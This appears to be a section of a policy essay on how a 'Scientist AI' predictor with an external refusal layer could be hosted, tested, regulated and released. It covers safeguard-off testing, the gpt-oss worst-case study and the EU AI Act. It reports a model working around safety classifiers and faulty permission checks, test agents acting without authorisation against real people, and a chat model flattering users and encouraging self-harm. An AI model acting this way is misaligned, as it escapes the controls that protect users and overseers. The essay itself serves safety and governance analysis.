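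The extra safeguards include classifiers that screen exchanges with the model as they happen. Anthropic can therefore give more help to a biologist who passes its checks without retraining anything. The operator of a hosted Scientist AI could likewise give more help to an engineer whose employer it had confirmed, by setting a higher threshold, α, for that engineer.

An operator can also redirect a risky query instead of refusing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the previous version, Fable 5, automatically passed higher-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A hosted Scientist AI could likewise send such queries to a predictor that knows less about dangerous subjects, though the scaffold would have to check that predictor's answers too.

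Hosting also lets the operator correct mistakes. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still block some harmless requests. Casper and colleagues give an example in which the model itself was at fault. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, which it could not have done for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

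Claude has trained-in safeguards as well as external classifiers, and Mythos 5.1 still refuses many malicious requests that the classifiers let through. A Scientist AI predictor has no trained-in safeguards, so it would answer a query that the external refusal layer wrongly passed. A hosted Scientist AI would therefore depend more heavily on identity checks, usage limits and monitoring for suspicious patterns of queries.

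The predictor would have one advantage over Claude, which can act as an agent. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. The predictor only returns a number, so it has no comparable way to get around its own refusal layer, though an agent built on it might have one.

Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. The first three do not prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

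### Why testers switch safeguards off

If a model refuses a dangerous request during a test, the testers learn that a safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have helped. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore sometimes tests models with the developer's classifiers switched off, and AISI's *Incident Report* says the purpose is to measure the models' underlying capabilities.

Anthropic similarly used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, without the safeguards against harmful requests, for some tests of chemical and biological knowledge because refusals were lowering the scores. That snapshot is the closest equivalent of a bare predictor. The system card describes the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 itself as "more permissive" in one passage and absent in another, but the model's refusals show that it has some.

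Based on the tests, Anthropic treated the model as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Testing only Fable 5.1, with its classifiers on, could have hidden the ability that makes those classifiers necessary.

A Scientist AI predictor would be easier to test because testers would leave out the harm check and query exactly the network that the developer planned to deploy. Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot, by contrast, had different weights from the final model and still occasionally refused or underperformed.

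The developer could keep the predictor on its own machines and give approved testers access with the refusal layer off, so they would not need their own copy of the weights. That avoids creating another copy that someone could steal, although a few tests, such as those that examine the network's internal activity, would need deeper access.

Tests without safeguards can be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence that this caused harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. It is now restricting that access, monitoring tests as they run and checking more carefully that each task has an intended solution. In October, AISI published an update on these changes and the work that remains.

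A predictor that only returns probabilities could not take such actions, but testers might turn it into an agent to find out what a weight holder could do with it. They would then need the same precautions.

Outside testers may also have too little time. In *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), one interviewee told Axios that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get five days. Rushed testing is a bigger problem when the weights will be released publicly than when the model will be hosted, because the developer cannot withdraw released weights if a later test finds something worse.

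### OpenAI's worst-case study

The best-known test of this kind on an open-weight model is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before its release. To estimate the release's worst-case risks, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models.

The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models would, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

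*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a more worrying reading of the same study. On a test of practical biological know-how, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models on that test, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A small gain over other open models is less reassuring if those models are all close to expert level.

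METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release of gpt-oss. METR (2025) explains that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but its margin of safety was still uncertain because o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations and OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but did not disclose them.

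METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR classed one of the most urgent recommendations as only partly addressed. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review METR's post before publication.

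The review also left out a risk that would be relevant to a Scientist AI predictor. A well-funded biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and then publish the improved version, giving less capable groups a model they could not have produced themselves. METR says this risk was outside the threat model it was asked to consider.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example, although Casper and colleagues, who looked for other such tests, may not have covered the most recent releases. Because developers of open-weight models cannot rely on safeguards after release, Tse and colleagues now recommend that they respond to warning signs at a lower level of capability than developers of hosted models do. That recommendation would apply especially strongly to a predictor whose only refusal layer is external.

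### Testing a predictor that only gives probabilities

The right test depends on who could gain access and to what:

| Situation | What the developer needs to test |
|---|---|
| Users query a hosted service | The guarded predictor, including attempts to mislead the layer |
| A customer runs the system on its own machines | The guarded predictor for ordinary use, and the bare one in case the customer omits the layer or loses the weights |
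| A thief takes the weights | The bare predictor, with and without the Explainer and other code |
| Anyone can download the weights | The bare predictor, alone and with other available models, before and after further training |

The last two rows would resemble OpenAI's study, except that testers wouldn't have to overcome refusals. METR had asked OpenAI to show which of a model's failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. A bare predictor would never refuse, so a failure would mean that it lacked the ability or that the testers had asked the question badly.

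The second possibility could be a serious problem. Most tests of dangerous ability score written answers, but the predictor returns a probability for a statement that someone else supplies. If testers include the correct answer among ten statements, they have already done part of the task for the predictor, and if they leave it out, even an excellent predictor has no chance to give it a high probability.

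A weight holder would probably use an open-weight chat model to suggest statements and the predictor to judge them. Testers could therefore compare the pair with the chat model alone on a harmless task, such as diagnosing a failed pump. If the chat model's first suggestion is right in 40 of 100 cases, and the predictor picks the right suggestion from the chat model's list in 60, the predictor has added 20 correct diagnoses. Testers would also need to measure how many wasted attempts the predictor's probabilities prevent.

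Such a result would go out of date as other models improved, because a better chat model could suggest better statements and make the same predictor more useful. A developer that hosts the predictor could repeat the test and tighten the layer. After a public release, it could still repeat the test but could do little about the result.

### A model and a system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system. According to Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act places some duties on providers of general-purpose models and others on those who provide or use AI systems.

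Under this distinction, the predictor is a model and the external refusal layer is part of the system around it. The model's weights produce the harm estimates, while separate code handles the wording of H, the threshold and the decision to withhold an answer. This classification follows from the text of the Act, but there appears to be no official ruling on this kind of design.

A predictor might not count as a general-purpose model. Gomes explains that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use two indicative criteria: the model took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a predictor with ten billion weights, trained on ten trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²³ operations and meet the first criterion.

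The second is less clear, because the predictor returns probabilities, although somebody could use them to build text word by word. The guidelines are not binding, and the Act's definition depends on whether a model can perform a wide range of tasks. A general predictor would probably meet that definition, but a monitor specialised in detecting harm might not.

The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times as many as in the example. The Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must test these models, reduce the systemic risks and keep the models secure.

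Although these duties concern the model, a provider that hosts the predictor could still rely partly on the external refusal layer. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safety measure. Under the Code, measures should also suit how the provider distributes the model. A provider that publishes the weights could hardly claim that a filter gives the same protection, because any user can run the model without it.

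*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the Code recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and instead encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to the businesses that will use the model. Developers of a Scientist AI predictor could usefully warn these businesses plainly that the weights contain no refusals.

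Gomes identifies a gap in the rules for people who alter a model. They become responsible as providers only if the modification is significant, and the Commission's indicative threshold is one-third of the computing used to train the original. In the example above, that would be 2 × 10²³ operations, far more than it takes to remove a chat model's refusals. Someone who runs the predictor without its external refusal layer does not modify the model.

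That person might still have duties as the provider or user of an AI system. The Act exempts individuals from users' duties for purely personal, non-professional activity, though other laws would still apply to theft or sabotage. The Act could make a company keep the refusal layer on a commercial service, but it offers much less control over private use.

### Who should be able to get the weights?

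Toh and Jain propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, each with its own rules for access. They would let anyone download the weights of systems for learning, control access to the more capable systems for research and development, and keep the weights of the most powerful systems off public websites. Each system would be rated on four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its use and demonstrated safety. It would go into the highest tier that any one of these indicates.

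A Scientist AI predictor would score very low on autonomy because it only responds to queries, but a highly capable one could still be placed in the top tier. Toh and Jain also say that a system whose safeguards people can remove should have the narrowest access within its tier, or move up a tier until its developer shows otherwise. This would clearly apply to any copy of the predictor outside the developer's control, because whoever holds it could remove the external refusal layer.

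Özcan and colleagues likewise want developers to release models only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They point out that licence terms are a weak substitute for control of the weights, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a licence prohibiting it. A licence requiring customers to keep the external refusal layer on would have the same weakness once the weights leaked.

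Releasing the predictor in stages gives the developer a chance to learn before losing control of the model. The developer could start with hosted access, study how people try to misuse the service, and later license the predictor to a few customers. Publication is the only step it cannot undo, so staging helps only if the developer is willing to stop before then.

One argument for open release is that restricting weights would exclude some users. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors commonly used for AI. If companies restrict their weights, users elsewhere may come to depend on foreign providers or turn to unmonitored informal services. Gomes would prefer wide distribution with controls built into hardware, but this approach would have to overcome the difficulties with protected hardware already described.

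Institutions also have practical reasons to hold weights. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* says that American government laboratories may need to keep a particular version for years and run it without depending on an outside service. A flood agency could need to run its predictor locally when a storm cuts its internet connection. Argonne adds that an institution with its own model must still design and enforce permissions, audit logs and other controls.

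Gomes's other main argument, that hosted models are also vulnerable to fine-tuning, is less persuasive for a Scientist AI. If a customer fine-tuned a hosted predictor, the external refusal layer would stay in place, and the operator could take the harm estimates from an unaltered copy. Withholding the weights therefore protects an external safeguard better than a trained-in one, although users may still find harmful queries that the layer wrongly allows.

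Releasing the weights could help outside researchers check a developer's claim that its predictor has no hidden goals, because some tests for deception require them. But consequence-invariance is a property of the training, so researchers could not establish it from the finished weights alone. They would also need to know what data the developer used, how it scored the answers and how it chose among saved versions of the network.

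Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues for releasing training data and code as well as weights. LawZero could publish much of its data and code but keep the weights private. A wealthy group might use this material to train its own predictor, but that would cost far more than downloading a finished one. Giving auditors controlled access to the weights would help answer questions that the published material leaves open.

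A third view is that the decision should depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models and sources. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to Toh and Jain, but it wanted the government to prepare to act if that changed. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models.

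This seems the fairest standard for a small monitor fine-tuned from an open-weight model that is already public. A large predictor trained from scratch might add much more, particularly if its probabilities were better calibrated than those of any available model. The right comparison would be with the best chat models altered to stop refusing, since a malicious user would not choose one that refused.

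The baseline for such comparisons keeps rising. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said it would publish the full weights within days, Scientific American reported. Each such release makes the next one look less significant. If ten releases in a row each add 4 points to the best open-weight score on a dangerous skill, the score rises by 40 points, even though each release stays within a limit of 5. The external refusal layer has the same problem when many answers pass its test separately, but the scaffold could keep a running total across answers, while no one has the authority to keep one across all AI developers.

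Marginal risk can also be a reason to wait. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. A predictor that would add a dangerous ability today might add little in a year if other developers have released equivalent models by then. If none have, the developer has good reason to keep waiting.

### What LawZero has said

LawZero does not appear to have said publicly whether it will release its predictor's weights. On its research page, it promises predictions that people can audit and verify, but does not say who would hold the weights.

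Bengio and colleagues say they do not intend to deploy the predictor by itself, which suggests they would be reluctant to publish the weights of a powerful version. But this does not rule out licensing a monitor to other AI companies or publishing a small research model.

LawZero will have to decide how to protect the weights before it has a product to release. If it trains a capable predictor with the computing that NVIDIA donated, the weights will be worth stealing immediately, even if the external refusal layer does not yet exist.
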